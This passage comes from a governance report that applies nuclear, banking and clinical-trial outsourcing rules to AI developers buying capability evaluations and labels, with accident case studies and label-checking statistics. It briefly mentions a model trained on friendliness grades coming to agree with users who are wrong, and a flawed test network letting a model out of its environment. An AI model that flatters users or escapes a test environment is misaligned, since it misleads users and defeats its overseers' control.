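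International definitions of the intelligent customer are shorter. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it as an organisation or individual that can specify a product or service and then assess whether the supplier delivered it, according to a 2011 publication cited in the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025). This definition leaves out understanding the need and supervising the work. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association includes supervision and requires operators to have enough competent staff in house to do it. It also requires operators to always have staff who understand the plant's safety case, design and actual operation. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) adds to the British definition that the customer must "own the outputs".

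### What to buy, and how closely to watch it

ONR expects operators to have a "make or buy" policy for choosing between staff and contractors. Cost may influence the choice, but it may not override safety. Operators must show that they use the policy, because contracting can grow one purchase at a time without anyone deciding that it should. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum uses the term "salami slicing" for dividing a large change into small ones, which can hide its scale.

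The operator must also assess the effects of losing a supplier. The risk is higher when the service is scarce and in demand, when the work requires knowledge of the particular site, and when neither the operator nor the market has a qualified replacement. An operator that depends on a single supplier for essential safety work must justify that dependence and plan for the end of the contract. Many AI evaluation contracts would look vulnerable by these criteria. There are few suppliers, developers need them most in the weeks before a release, and a firm that has tested a developer's last four models knows things about them that a new supplier would have to learn.

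Under ONR's "graded approach", an operator supervises a contractor more closely when the work matters more to safety, and may supervise less closely when the contractor has a good record and sound quality checks of its own. This saves experts' time, but the inspection model implies that the operator still needs to audit trusted contractors occasionally.

ONR treats the board of directors as the ultimate intelligent customer. The board must own the policy on contractors, monitor their work, and make sure someone challenges decisions that would reduce the core safety capability. Directors need training for this role. An AI developer's directors probably could not assess a virology test themselves, but they could ask which staff can and what would happen if they left.

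### Challenging an analysis without being able to do it

When a contractor prepares a safety case, ONR expects the operator to check that the contractor is qualified, follows a suitable method, and uses the right data and assumptions. The operator must also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator, but it need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) appears to demand more. The design authority, the part of an operator that looks after the plant's design and the basis for its safety, must know the design calculations in detail and be able to reproduce them if necessary. But a footnote adds that operators normally meet this requirement through a close contract with the designer, whose work they oversee. The person who can repeat the calculation can therefore work for another company, as long as the operator understands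 the result. Human Factors 101 is stricter than either guide, because it asks whether the customer could do the work itself.

By ONR's standard, a developer would need staff who could find the weak points in any evaluation it buys, though not a team that could build every one. It would also need a way to have an evaluation repeated. Its contract should therefore give it the tasks, the code and the full records, since another firm couldn't rerun the test without them.

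### Who counts as in-house staff

ONR regards direct employment as the most secure source of core safety capability, but also accepts embedded contractors and staff on loan from a parent company. The operator must make sure that the parent can't recall loaned staff without arrangements to replace their skills. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum counts contractors who continuously fill a role needed for safe operation as part of the organisation. It doesn't count those who come in for a particular task, such as maintaining a crane or writing safety cases in a busy period, and the operator needs its own intelligent customers to oversee them.

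ONR always regards the company that designed the reactor as an outside resource, even though it may know more about the plant than anyone else. Early in a project the designer holds much of the design knowledge, so the operator must plan how to bring that knowledge into its own organisation as construction proceeds. ONR also expects the operator to protect its access to that knowledge in case the designer goes bankrupt or merges with another company. The designer may not bypass the design authority by dealing directly with the people who run the plant.

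For an AI developer, the closest parallel is the firm that designed an evaluation. That firm best understands the evaluation's tasks and scoring, so the developer will turn to it for explanations. Under ONR's rule, the developer could consult the firm for years but could not count the firm's experts among the people who judge the evaluation. It would also need to learn from the firm, so that its own staff could answer more of the questions at each release.

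Operators record their safety posts, and the people who fill them, in a document or database called the nuclear baseline. ONR wants the baseline to show enough direct employees to maintain the intelligent customer capability and to allow for leave, training and sickness. That allowance can be large. In the medical grading example, good reviewers needed 185 hours to regrade a sample, or five weeks at 37 hours a week. A reviewer who can give the task only 70 per cent of her time would need seven weeks. ONR also says that one person should not both carry out an activity and oversee it, so the engineer who built a test should not also accept it.

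### The questions inspectors ask

An organisation chart can list an intelligent customer who has never rejected anything. To find out whether the capability is real, ONR's inspectors pick examples of contracted work and ask the operator to explain:

- how it knows when it needs outside expertise;
- how the work bears on the safety case;
- where the specification came from;
- how it assessed the technical quality of the bids;
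- why this contractor suited this task;
- how it monitored the effect of the work on safety, and decided that the effect was acceptable;
- how it evaluated the finished product and concluded that it was good enough.

They also ask whether the operator can lead the presentation of its safety arguments to the regulator.

Suppose a developer pays a firm to test whether its model could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. The firm builds an environment with 200 tasks and reports that the model solved 62 of them, or 31 per cent. The developer's policy calls for extra safeguards at 40 per cent.

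If an inspector asks where the specification came from, someone on the developer's staff should be able to defend each choice in it, starting from the policy. For a biology test, they might explain that the developer wants to know whether the model helps novices past the steps where they usually fail, so it asked for tasks on those steps. It switched off the model's safeguards because it was testing what the model could do, and it gave the model the tools and number of attempts that a determined user would have. Saying only that the developer ordered the firm's standard biology test would be a poor answer, because it doesn't connect the test to the decision.

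The developer could show how it evaluated the product by describing what its staff did with the test records. Suppose they read 40 of the 138 failed attempts and found six in which a file had not loaded, so the model could not have completed the task. If the same fault affected 15 per cent of all failures, about 21 tasks were broken. Dropping those tasks would raise the score to about 35 per cent. If the model would have solved them all, the score would be about 41 per cent. The true result could therefore lie on either side of the threshold, even though the summary alone showed a comfortable margin. The developer should have the broken tasks run again before it accepts the report.

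The developer doesn't have to present a nuclear-style safety case to a regulator, but its staff could explain the result to the executives who decide on the release, or to an independent assessor. They should be able to say why the tasks represent the danger, what a score of 31 per cent does and doesn't rule out, and how the result might change with better tools. They could bring the evaluation firm along for details, but if they had to forward every question to the firm, the developer would fail the test even if all the firm's answers were correct.

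### Banks and drug sponsors

Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (2019), banks also remain fully responsible for the functions they outsource. A bank's board can't delegate its own duties, such as setting strategy and deciding how much risk to take. The bank must also keep enough substance to avoid becoming an "empty shell" that holds a licence while others run the business. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook requires many firms to retain the expertise to supervise outsourced functions effectively.

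The European Banking Authority's guidelines also require an exit plan for critical or important functions. The bank must be able to move the function to another supplier, take it back in house, or stop the business that depends on it. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, in *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021), tells firms to plan separately for an orderly exit and for a "stressed" one, such as one forced by a supplier's insolvency. An AI developer could check whether it has the same three options. If its only evaluation supplier failed a week before a release, it might find no substitute and have no team to run the evaluation itself, but it could still delay the release. That plan is credible only if the developer has decided in advance to accept the delay.

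Banks may share the cost of auditing a supplier or use certificates that the supplier provides, but for critical functions they should not rely on those certificates alone over time. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms' IT suppliers since January 2025. For technically complex services, it requires the firm to verify that the auditors, whether its own or hired, have the skills to do the audit, so a bank that hires auditors must still assess their competence.

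The rules for drug trials are more permissive. The sponsor of a trial, usually a drug company, often pays a contract research organisation to run much of it. ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice adopted in January 2025, lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its trial activities, but the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for the participants' safety and the reliability of the data. It must choose a suitable contractor, have access to the information it needs for oversight, and oversee important work, including work the contractor passes to subcontractors. It also needs qualified people and medical advice. The guideline sets no minimum number of employees and has no equivalent of the empty-shell rule, so a small biotechnology company can run a trial with a handful of staff.

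US federal regulations on trials of new drugs go further by letting a sponsor transfer its legal obligations to a contract research organisation in writing. The regulator can then act against the contractor as it would against the sponsor. Any obligation that the document doesn't mention stays with the sponsor.

Drug regulators may be able to accept sponsors that employ few experts because other people also protect patients. An ethics committee reviews the trial before it starts, the doctors who treat participants have duties of their own, and a regulator examines the data before the sponsor may sell the drug. Nuclear operators and banks make many daily decisions that no outsider reviews first. AI developers are more like them, since a developer can usually release a model without anyone else's approval.

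Apart from the American provision, all three regimes keep the customer responsible for the outcome when it hires a contractor. In practice, the customer must choose the contractor, obtain enough information to oversee the work, and act when the work is poor. The regimes differ in how much knowledge they require for this. Nuclear operators must name the posts and show that competent people fill them. Banks need skilled staff and a way to exit the contract. A sponsor must oversee important work, but has more freedom to choose its expert advisers.

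### Whether the rules prevent failures

These rules are based on experience. ONR justifies its guide by pointing to construction problems at two nuclear power stations and to accidents such as Buncefield and Deepwater Horizon, in which decisions about contractors played a part. The guide cites regulations, standards and professional guidance, but no study that compares failure rates at operators with more and less in-house expertise. No well-known study makes this comparison for banks or drug sponsors either. Such a study would be difficult in the nuclear industry because there are few operators, serious accidents are rare, and every operator in a country works under the same rules.

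The British Energy audit offers some evidence that cutting staff and using contractors can cause harm. The inspectorate was already worried about weak safety reviews, late modifications and poor technical advice before it examined the company's staffing, and it then found missing experts and overloaded supervisors. But it had no comparable company that had kept its staff, and the pressures of privatisation might have caused some of the same problems. Some groups of employees also thought the cuts had made their work more focused and efficient. The inspectors warned that the harm from cutting staff and using contractors is not always obvious straight away, so a few years without visible problems prove little either way.

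The evidence for the problem is therefore stronger than the evidence for the remedies. Inspectors can find out whether a company understands what it has bought, and the British Energy case shows that a company can lose that understanding without noticing. But nobody has measured how many failures a written policy, a register of experts or an exit plan prevents. Each also takes up time that experts could spend reviewing contractors' work.

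### What does not carry over to AI

Nuclear operators can rely on existing standards when they outsource work. Engineers follow established codes, and ONR expects operators to look for contractors with recognised quality certificates. A reviewer can then challenge an analysis by showing that it departs from the accepted method. AI developers have no comparable agreement on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so they must set more of the standards themselves. ONR's view that the customer need not be able to do the analysis may therefore be too lenient for AI testing. When no accepted method exists, a reviewer may have to try a method herself to learn whether it works.

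A developer has the advantage that its own staff trained the model, while a nuclear operator usually buys a plant that someone else designed. But ONR expects a design authority to understand in detail why the design is as it is, and no developer can do this for a trained model. The developer's engineers choose the data and the training method, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody specified. Because the engineers can't work out from the design what the model will do, the developer depends on tests far more than a nuclear operator does. It is therefore more important that the developer can judge the tests it buys.

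The graded approach is also harder for AI developers to apply. A nuclear operator can trace a pump to the safety function it serves and supervise the supplier accordingly, but a developer may not know which of its purchases affect safety. For example, it might treat a contract to grade the friendliness of answers as harmless, then find that training on the grades made the model agree with users who were wrong. Until developers can predict such effects better, they have reason to supervise routine labelling more closely than its apparent importance suggests.

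Nuclear staffing plans are also designed for a technology that changes slowly. A reactor runs for decades, which gives its operator years to learn from the designer. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a reviewer who understood last year's evaluation may miss what is wrong with this year's. A register of experts that the developer updated only every few years would be of little use.

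The largest difference is that a developer in Britain, the EU or the United States needs no licence to train and release a model. It does not first have to prove to a regulator that its organisation can do so safely, although some AI laws impose other duties. It also lacks the nuclear operator's strict liability, from which the British inspectors derived the duty to be an intelligent customer. A developer's board can still adopt the seven principles and ask its own staff the inspectors' questions. But the inspectorate could order British Energy to stop cutting jobs, whereas a developer could dismiss half of its evaluation team without anyone's consent, and outsiders might learn of it only from a former employee.

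## Accident investigations: what happened when customers lost their expertise

Inspectors found gaps in British Energy's expertise before those gaps had contributed to an accident. Other investigators examined the customer's role after a failure. Three of their cases concern a military aircraft, a space shuttle and a nuclear power station under construction. In all three, the customer misjudged safety work it had bought, but lost expertise explains some of these failures much better than others.

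### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds its crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned for Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry.

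Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. The manufacturers had created this danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979, and adding permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The crew could not reach that part of the lower fuselage, and it had no fire suppression system.

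The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case that should have identified the hazard. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. A ministry group called the Nimrod Integrated Project Team managed the contract and carried out the third phase, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

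The Review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified" in the work the ministry had paid for. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work from its customer at handover meetings in 2004. But the ministry's team had not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.

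A reader could have noticed how many entries were open without understanding fuel systems. In the inspection model's terms, the share of the work that the customer checked (a) was close to zero, so it hardly mattered whether its reviewers could recognise a bad analysis (q). Hiring QinetiQ did not help, because the ministry did not check QinetiQ's work either.

Knowledge mattered more in the third phase, when the ministry's team had to decide what to do about the open hazards. The team wrongly classed H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, but the customer's own staff made this mistake. People who flew and repaired the aircraft might have corrected it, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had any part in the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

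Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. BAE Systems replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so the RAF's own investigators relied on photographs and recording equipment. British and American accident specialists confirmed their main conclusions, although the coroner disagreed with Haddon-Cave about where the fuel came from. The dispute over the cause does not affect the finding that the ministry accepted an unfinished safety case.

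The ministry may still have had people who could have done better. According to a BBC report preserved by News Sniffer, the Review criticised a senior officer for delegating the project "wholesale" to an inexperienced civilian and for failing to use the resources available in his own team. On this account, the ministry had more expertise than it applied to the safety case.

At the same time, the ministry was losing engineers and the people who supervised them. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a decline in aircraft engineering skills and the abolition of the RAF chief engineer post. The ministry also stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a layer of senior officers above the project leaders. The Nimrod team leader told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when that layer was removed.

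The ministry's logistics organisation, which included the Nimrod team, had a target of cutting its costs by 20 per cent in about five years. In 2002 it launched a programme to turn itself from mainly a "provider" into an "intelligent decider". It also accepted advice from the consultancy McKinsey to cut its staff by 20 to 40 per cent. It therefore planned to rely more on judging other people's work, but with far fewer staff to do so. A review team had warned in 1998 of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, but officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

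Other causes would have remained even if the ministry had kept all its engineers. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Constant reorganisation distracted the team's leaders, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan added to their work. The replacement aircraft was also late. If it had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006.

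Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write and maintain safety cases themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and engineers. This is stricter than ONR's position that a contractor may write a safety case if the operator can challenge it. Haddon-Cave cites similar evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a senior railway inspector testified that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would not begin by assuming that an aircraft was safe.

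The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (UK MAA, 2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator created in response. The government rejected his new name for safety cases but not his proposal to bring them in house. He gave less absolute advice in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil industry. He said a company that has to outsource should write rigorous contracts and remain an intelligent customer, and he warned his audience not to "outsource your thinking".

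### Columbia

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose findings Spaceflight Now reproduced, established that the foam had critically damaged the wing's leading edge. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven crew members.

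NASA had by then handed much of the shuttle's daily operation to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The Board found that NASA had lost many people with hands-on knowledge of the shuttle's systems through years of staff cuts and outsourcing, which weakened its ability to oversee safety. Boeing engineers analysed the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit, as part of a debris assessment team that also included NASA engineers. They used Crater, a Boeing program that estimated how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

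Crater was a poor tool for this task. Its developers had calibrated it on small pieces of debris, and the Board estimated that the foam had about 400 times the volume of those pieces. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before. Crater modelled tiles, but the leading edge was made of carbon panels, so the team had to assess the panels by a separate method based on ice impacts.

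The Crater program predicted damage to the tiles, but the assessment team discounted the result, as Nextgov's *Board blasts shuttle analysis* (2003) reported. Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests, so the team expected the real damage to be smaller. This correction was reasonable for small debris, but nobody had shown that it held for a piece of foam hundreds of times larger.

The team gave the mission's managers an even more reassuring version. It told them that it saw no threat to flight safety, and its slides gave little prominence to the gap between the foam strike and the test data. Some engineers wanted images of the wing taken from the ground or from military satellites, but NASA's managers declined to request them. The Board traced that decision through phone calls, emails and mission logs in a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

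The Board found all of NASA's tools for assessing debris damage inadequate, so the agency could not have rerun the analysis with a better one. But it still employed engineers who knew they needed more evidence. Their knowledge did not help because the managers who accepted the analysis lacked it and did not ask what the Crater model could predict. To see the problem, the managers only needed to know how the foam compared with the debris on which Boeing had tested Crater. An AI developer's executives could make the same mistake if they relied on a reassuring score from a test that the supplier had validated only on much weaker models.

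A better analysis could have given the crew a chance of survival, though it could not have prevented the damage, which occurred less than two minutes after take-off. A study for the Board concluded that another shuttle might have rescued the crew, at considerable risk, if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight.

In a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the Board blamed NASA's management practices as much as the foam, and linked the accident to the agency's budgets, history and culture and to changing political priorities. It did not regard the contractor's analysis as the main cause. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They were also under pressure to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004.

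The Board recommended validated models of debris damage, images of every shuttle in orbit, and better training for mission managers. It also called for an independent engineering authority within NASA that would control technical requirements and have no responsibility for costs or schedules. These measures would give NASA's experts better tools and more power over decisions without requiring the agency to take back the work it had contracted out.

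### Olkiluoto 3

The failures at Olkiluoto 3, a nuclear power station in Finland, killed nobody because they were found during construction. The owner, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), had ordered the complete plant from a group led by the French company Areva NP. The reactor was the first of its design, and Areva used many subcontractors to build it. *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks* says that managing such a large network was a new challenge for the Finnish nuclear industry, since subcontractors' mistakes during construction could affect the plant's safety once it was running.

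In 2006 the Finnish regulator, STUK, spent four months investigating quality problems at the site, including faults in the concrete under the reactor and in the steel lining of its containment building. Some of the subcontractors had never worked on a nuclear plant. Nuclear Engineering International reported that STUK criticised both TVO and Areva for giving subcontractors too little guidance, and concluded that the detailed design had needed more work than expected. TVO had planned to open the plant in May 2009 and at first announced a delay of one year, but regular production did not begin until 2023.

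TVO had not lost expertise in the way British Energy had. It had run two reactors on the same site for about 25 years, but this had given its staff little practice in building one. An engineer who maintains a reactor learns how it behaves and which parts wear out, but not how to explain nuclear welding standards to a firm that has never had to meet them, or how to tell from the firm's first week of work that it has misunderstood them. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity, since TVO had not overseen the building of a reactor for decades.

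A customer's ordinary knowledge of its own site can also matter. BankTrack's *Safety threats in Olkiluoto* (2007), a campaign leaflet that draws on documents from the authorities and the industry, describes a subcontractor that forgot about the Finnish winter when it designed the turbine building's foundation slab. It had ignored expansion and contraction from temperature changes, and the designers had to redo the plans completely. Anyone who had worked at Olkiluoto could have asked about the cold if they had seen the plans in time.

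Expert inspectors did not always catch faults. According to the leaflet, the manufacturer had to recast four of the five pieces of the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. STUK, TVO and Areva had all inspected the manufacturer's facility without noticing the problem. The leaflet was meant to collect bad news, so it does not show how many faults the same inspectors caught.

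STUK's criticism implies that a project like this one needs a schedule that leaves time for detailed design, and that both the owner and the vendor should make sure each subcontractor knows what nuclear work requires. An AI developer faces a similar problem when an evaluation firm pays another company to build the test network. The developer has no contract with that company and may not know what instructions it received, but a mistake in the network could still invalidate the result or let the model out of the test environment.

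### Which customer functions failed

Of the three investigators, Haddon-Cave used the idea of the intelligent customer most explicitly, and he concluded that the Nimrod team had not been an intelligent customer at any stage. The findings of the other two investigations also fit the five customer functions, though less closely.

| Customer function | Nimrod | Columbia | Olkiluoto 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
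| Knowing the need | The ministry ordered a safety case but treated it as paperwork | Managers saw no need for images of the wing | TVO and Areva underestimated the design work |
| Specifying | Crews and engineers had no say in the work | The team applied a model to debris far outside its tested range | Subcontractors received too little guidance |
| Setting standards | The team did not follow its own safety plan | NASA had no validated way to decide how much damage was dangerous | Nuclear standards existed, but some subcontractors did not know them |
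| Supervising | A junior employee ran the project without enough oversight | An inexperienced analyst ran the model | TVO and Areva had weak control over the supply chain |
| Reviewing and accepting | The team signed off work it had not read carefully | Managers did not ask about the model's limits | Inspectors missed some faults, but others came to light before the plant opened |

Reviewing and accepting the work was the last chance to stop each failure, and it required the least specialised knowledge. The ministry's team could have counted the open hazards, and NASA's managers could have asked about the size of the debris in the tests. Fixing the earlier functions would have taken more expertise, such as knowing how a Nimrod leaked fuel or how long it takes to design a new reactor in detail. A developer could therefore catch some bad work by training its executives to ask simple questions,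 but it would still need specialists to order the right work.

The ministry and NASA had both been losing expertise for years before their accidents, but neither made full use of the experts it still had. TVO lacked experience that it had not needed for a generation. Hiring more experts would have helped TVO the most, but it would have done little for NASA unless NASA also changed who could delay a decision.

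### The limits of inference from accidents

Investigators study organisations that had accidents, which makes it hard to tell whether a weakness they find is a cause or merely common. Suppose 80 of 100 organisations supervise their contractors poorly and 20 supervise them well, and that one in ten of each group has a serious accident. Investigators would write eight reports about poor supervisors and two about good ones. Someone who read only the reports would see poor supervision in 80 per cent of accidents, even though it had no effect on the risk. To find out whether supervision affects the risk, researchers would also have to examine the 90 organisations that had no accident.

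Haddon-Cave lists 12 parallels between the organisational causes of the Nimrod and Columbia accidents, including staff cuts, reorganisation and the dangers of outsourcing. These parallels alone don't show that such changes lead to accidents, because many large public bodies went through the same changes in those years without a similar accident.

Organisations with more in-house expertise have also failed. NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a decade before it signed its main contract with United Space Alliance. The Nimrod's three design flaws also predate the cuts that began in 1998. The RAF still had its chief engineer and full airworthiness audits then, yet it flew the aircraft for years without recognising the danger. The comparison is imperfect because the RAF did not yet have to produce a safety case, but a larger technical staff was clearly not enough to expose the flaws.

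Hindsight also makes a customer look less competent. Haddon-Cave knew that H73 was the hazard that mattered, whereas the ministry's team saw it as one entry in a long list. This objection applies less to the finding that the team had not read its contractor's reports carefully, because that would have been poor practice even if XV230 had landed safely.

A comparative study would avoid many of these problems, but research on contracting in nuclear power has concentrated on describing the risks. For example, SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, began the project behind *Safety related contractor activities at nuclear power plants* because the industry and its regulators were increasingly worried about contractors. The project aimed to identify the challenges and develop guidance for inspectors, which did not require comparing accident rates at plants that used more or fewer contractors.

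Serious accidents are so rare that this comparison is hard to make. Suppose reactors with weak customers had one serious accident in every 1,000 years of operation, and reactors with strong customers had half as many. With 10,000 reactor-years in each group, researchers would expect ten accidents in the first and five in the second. The world has roughly 400 power reactors, so collecting this much data would take about 50 years. Even then, the result would be weak evidence. If the two groups were equally safe and had 15 accidents between them, at least ten would fall in the first group about 15 per cent of the time by chance.

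Accident reports can show how a failure happened. Haddon-Cave used records and interviews to trace a single hazard from BAE Systems' unfinished analysis to the ministry's decision to tolerate it, and to identify the people who could have stopped it. This is good evidence that a customer can pay two expert companies and still accept defective safety work, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many mistakes an extra reviewer would catch. Researchers can measure that more easily for small, frequent errors, such as wrong labels in a training set, because they can plant errors and count how many a reviewer finds.

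## Experiments: how well a developer can check labels it buys

Developers can check the labels they buy by writing guidelines, hiding items with known answers among the ordinary work, giving the same item to several labellers, having experts regrade a sample, or testing the model after training. Comparing labellers with each other requires the least knowledge of the subject, but it misses the mistakes they share.

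### Guidelines and hidden items

The developer first has to define what counts as a good label. When OpenAI bought labels from Scale AI for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), its researchers sent written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. Examples help labellers with cases the instructions describe badly, but whoever chooses them must know the subject.

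A guideline can be clear and still be wrong for the developer's purpose. For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, labellers at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because labellers had to speculate about how people would use the answer, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content. They also told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same answer could get a good mark under one instruction and a bad mark under the other. The right instruction depends on what the model is for, so a developer can't find it by checking how carefully the labellers work.

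Hidden items test each labeller separately. In the medical grading example, the developer could mix 20 answers with known grades into each physician's work and require her to grade at least 18 of them correctly. A physician who grades 95 per cent of answers correctly would pass about 92 per cent of the time, but one who grades only 80 per cent correctly would still pass about 21 per cent of the time. A longer test would better distinguish the two physicians.

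The developer's own staff or embedded contractors must write the known answers, or at least approve them. If the labelling firm wrote them, it could pass them on to its graders, and any misunderstanding at the firm would become the standard. The questions must also be hard enough. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) chose four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Such questions show whether a labeller has understood the task, but not whether the labeller is a specialist or a careful generalist. A medical test needs cases that a competent non-specialist would get wrong, and a specialist has to write them.

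Hidden items stop working when labellers can recognise them, so the developer has to replace them regularly and keep them out of shared project files. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI left clients' instructions and training data in documents that anyone with the link could open.

### Why agreement misses shared errors

A developer can also give the same item to several labellers and measure how often they agree. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, which had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. A developer that ranked the groups by agreement alone would have preferred the unscreened one, though the screening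 may still have helped.

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy because people can make the same mistake. Suppose two physicians each mark the same 1,000 answers "correct" or "incorrect", and each gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 answers and they will disagree on about 180. A reviewer who reads those 180 will find nearly all the mistakes. But if both physicians rely on the same outdated guideline, they may get the same 100 wrong. Kappa will then be 1, and the reviewer will have no disagreements to read.

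Adding a third physician doesn't solve this. If three graders are each wrong on 10 per cent of answers, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent when their mistakes are unrelated, but on 10 per cent when they all make the same mistakes.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested majority voting. Labellers chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers compared these choices with their own. Single labellers matched the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three labellers matched them 77 per cent of the time. The majority would have reached 81 per cent if the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent and equally likely on every comparison. Some comparisons were probably so difficult or subjective that several labellers disagreed with the researchers at once. The researchers agreed with each other only about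 73 per cent of the time, so their own choices were an imperfect standard.

AI labellers can share errors too. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023) compared four models and found that they agreed more on some tasks than others. The study could not determine whether those tasks were easier or the models were all wrong in the same direction. To detect shared errors, a developer needs a reference from outside the group, such as known answers or a regrade by an expert who did not learn the task from the same instructions.

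### What a regraded sample proves

If experts regrade a random sample of 300 answers and find no errors, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate in the whole batch is below about 1 per cent. A batch of 10,000 answers could still contain up to about 100 errors. The limit comes from the chance of drawing 300 correct answers, which is (1 − p)³⁰⁰ if the true error rate is p. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. Statisticians estimate the limit by dividing 3 by the sample size, a shortcut they call the "rule of three".

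This assumes that the experts notice every error. If they miss 40 per cent of errors and never reject a correct answer, they will report only 60 per cent of the true rate. An observed rate of 3 per cent then means a true rate of 5 per cent (3 ÷ 0.6). The limits rise in the same proportion:

| Errors found in 300 answers | Observed rate | 95% upper limit if experts miss nothing | 95% upper limit if experts miss 40% |
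|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 8.6% |

False alarms push the estimate the other way. If s is the share of errors that the experts catch and f is the share of correct answers that they wrongly reject, then

true error rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.6 and f = 0.02, an observed error rate of 3 per cent means a true rate of only about 1.7 per cent, so the developer needs to know how its experts perform before it can interpret what they find. It can measure s by planting errors. If the experts catch 30 of 50, the best estimate of s is 0.6, but with so few planted errors s could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.72. Across that range, if there are no false alarms, an observed 3 per cent would mean a true rate of about 4 to 6.5 per cent. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot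 as real ones, or the developer will overestimate s.

A low overall error rate can hide one bad grader. If a physician graded 200 of the 10,000 answers and got half of them wrong, she would add only one percentage point to the error rate. A sample of 300 answers would include about six that she graded, three of them wrongly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that her error rate is below 10 per cent, the developer would need to check 29 of her grades and find no mistakes. Doing this for 50 graders would mean checking 1,450 grades, which would take about 240 hours at ten minutes each.

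Rare subjects need their own samples. If only 50 of the 10,000 questions concern pregnancy, the sample of 300 will contain one or two of them, so finding no errors in it is almost no evidence about the advice to pregnant women. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which subjects are dangerous enough to check separately.

### Whether generalists can check specialists

A 2023 experiment suggests that developers would miss many errors if they saved money by having educated generalists do the regrading. For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou, Stickland and colleagues asked people with doctorates, or working towards them, to write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent right, though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.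 Guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

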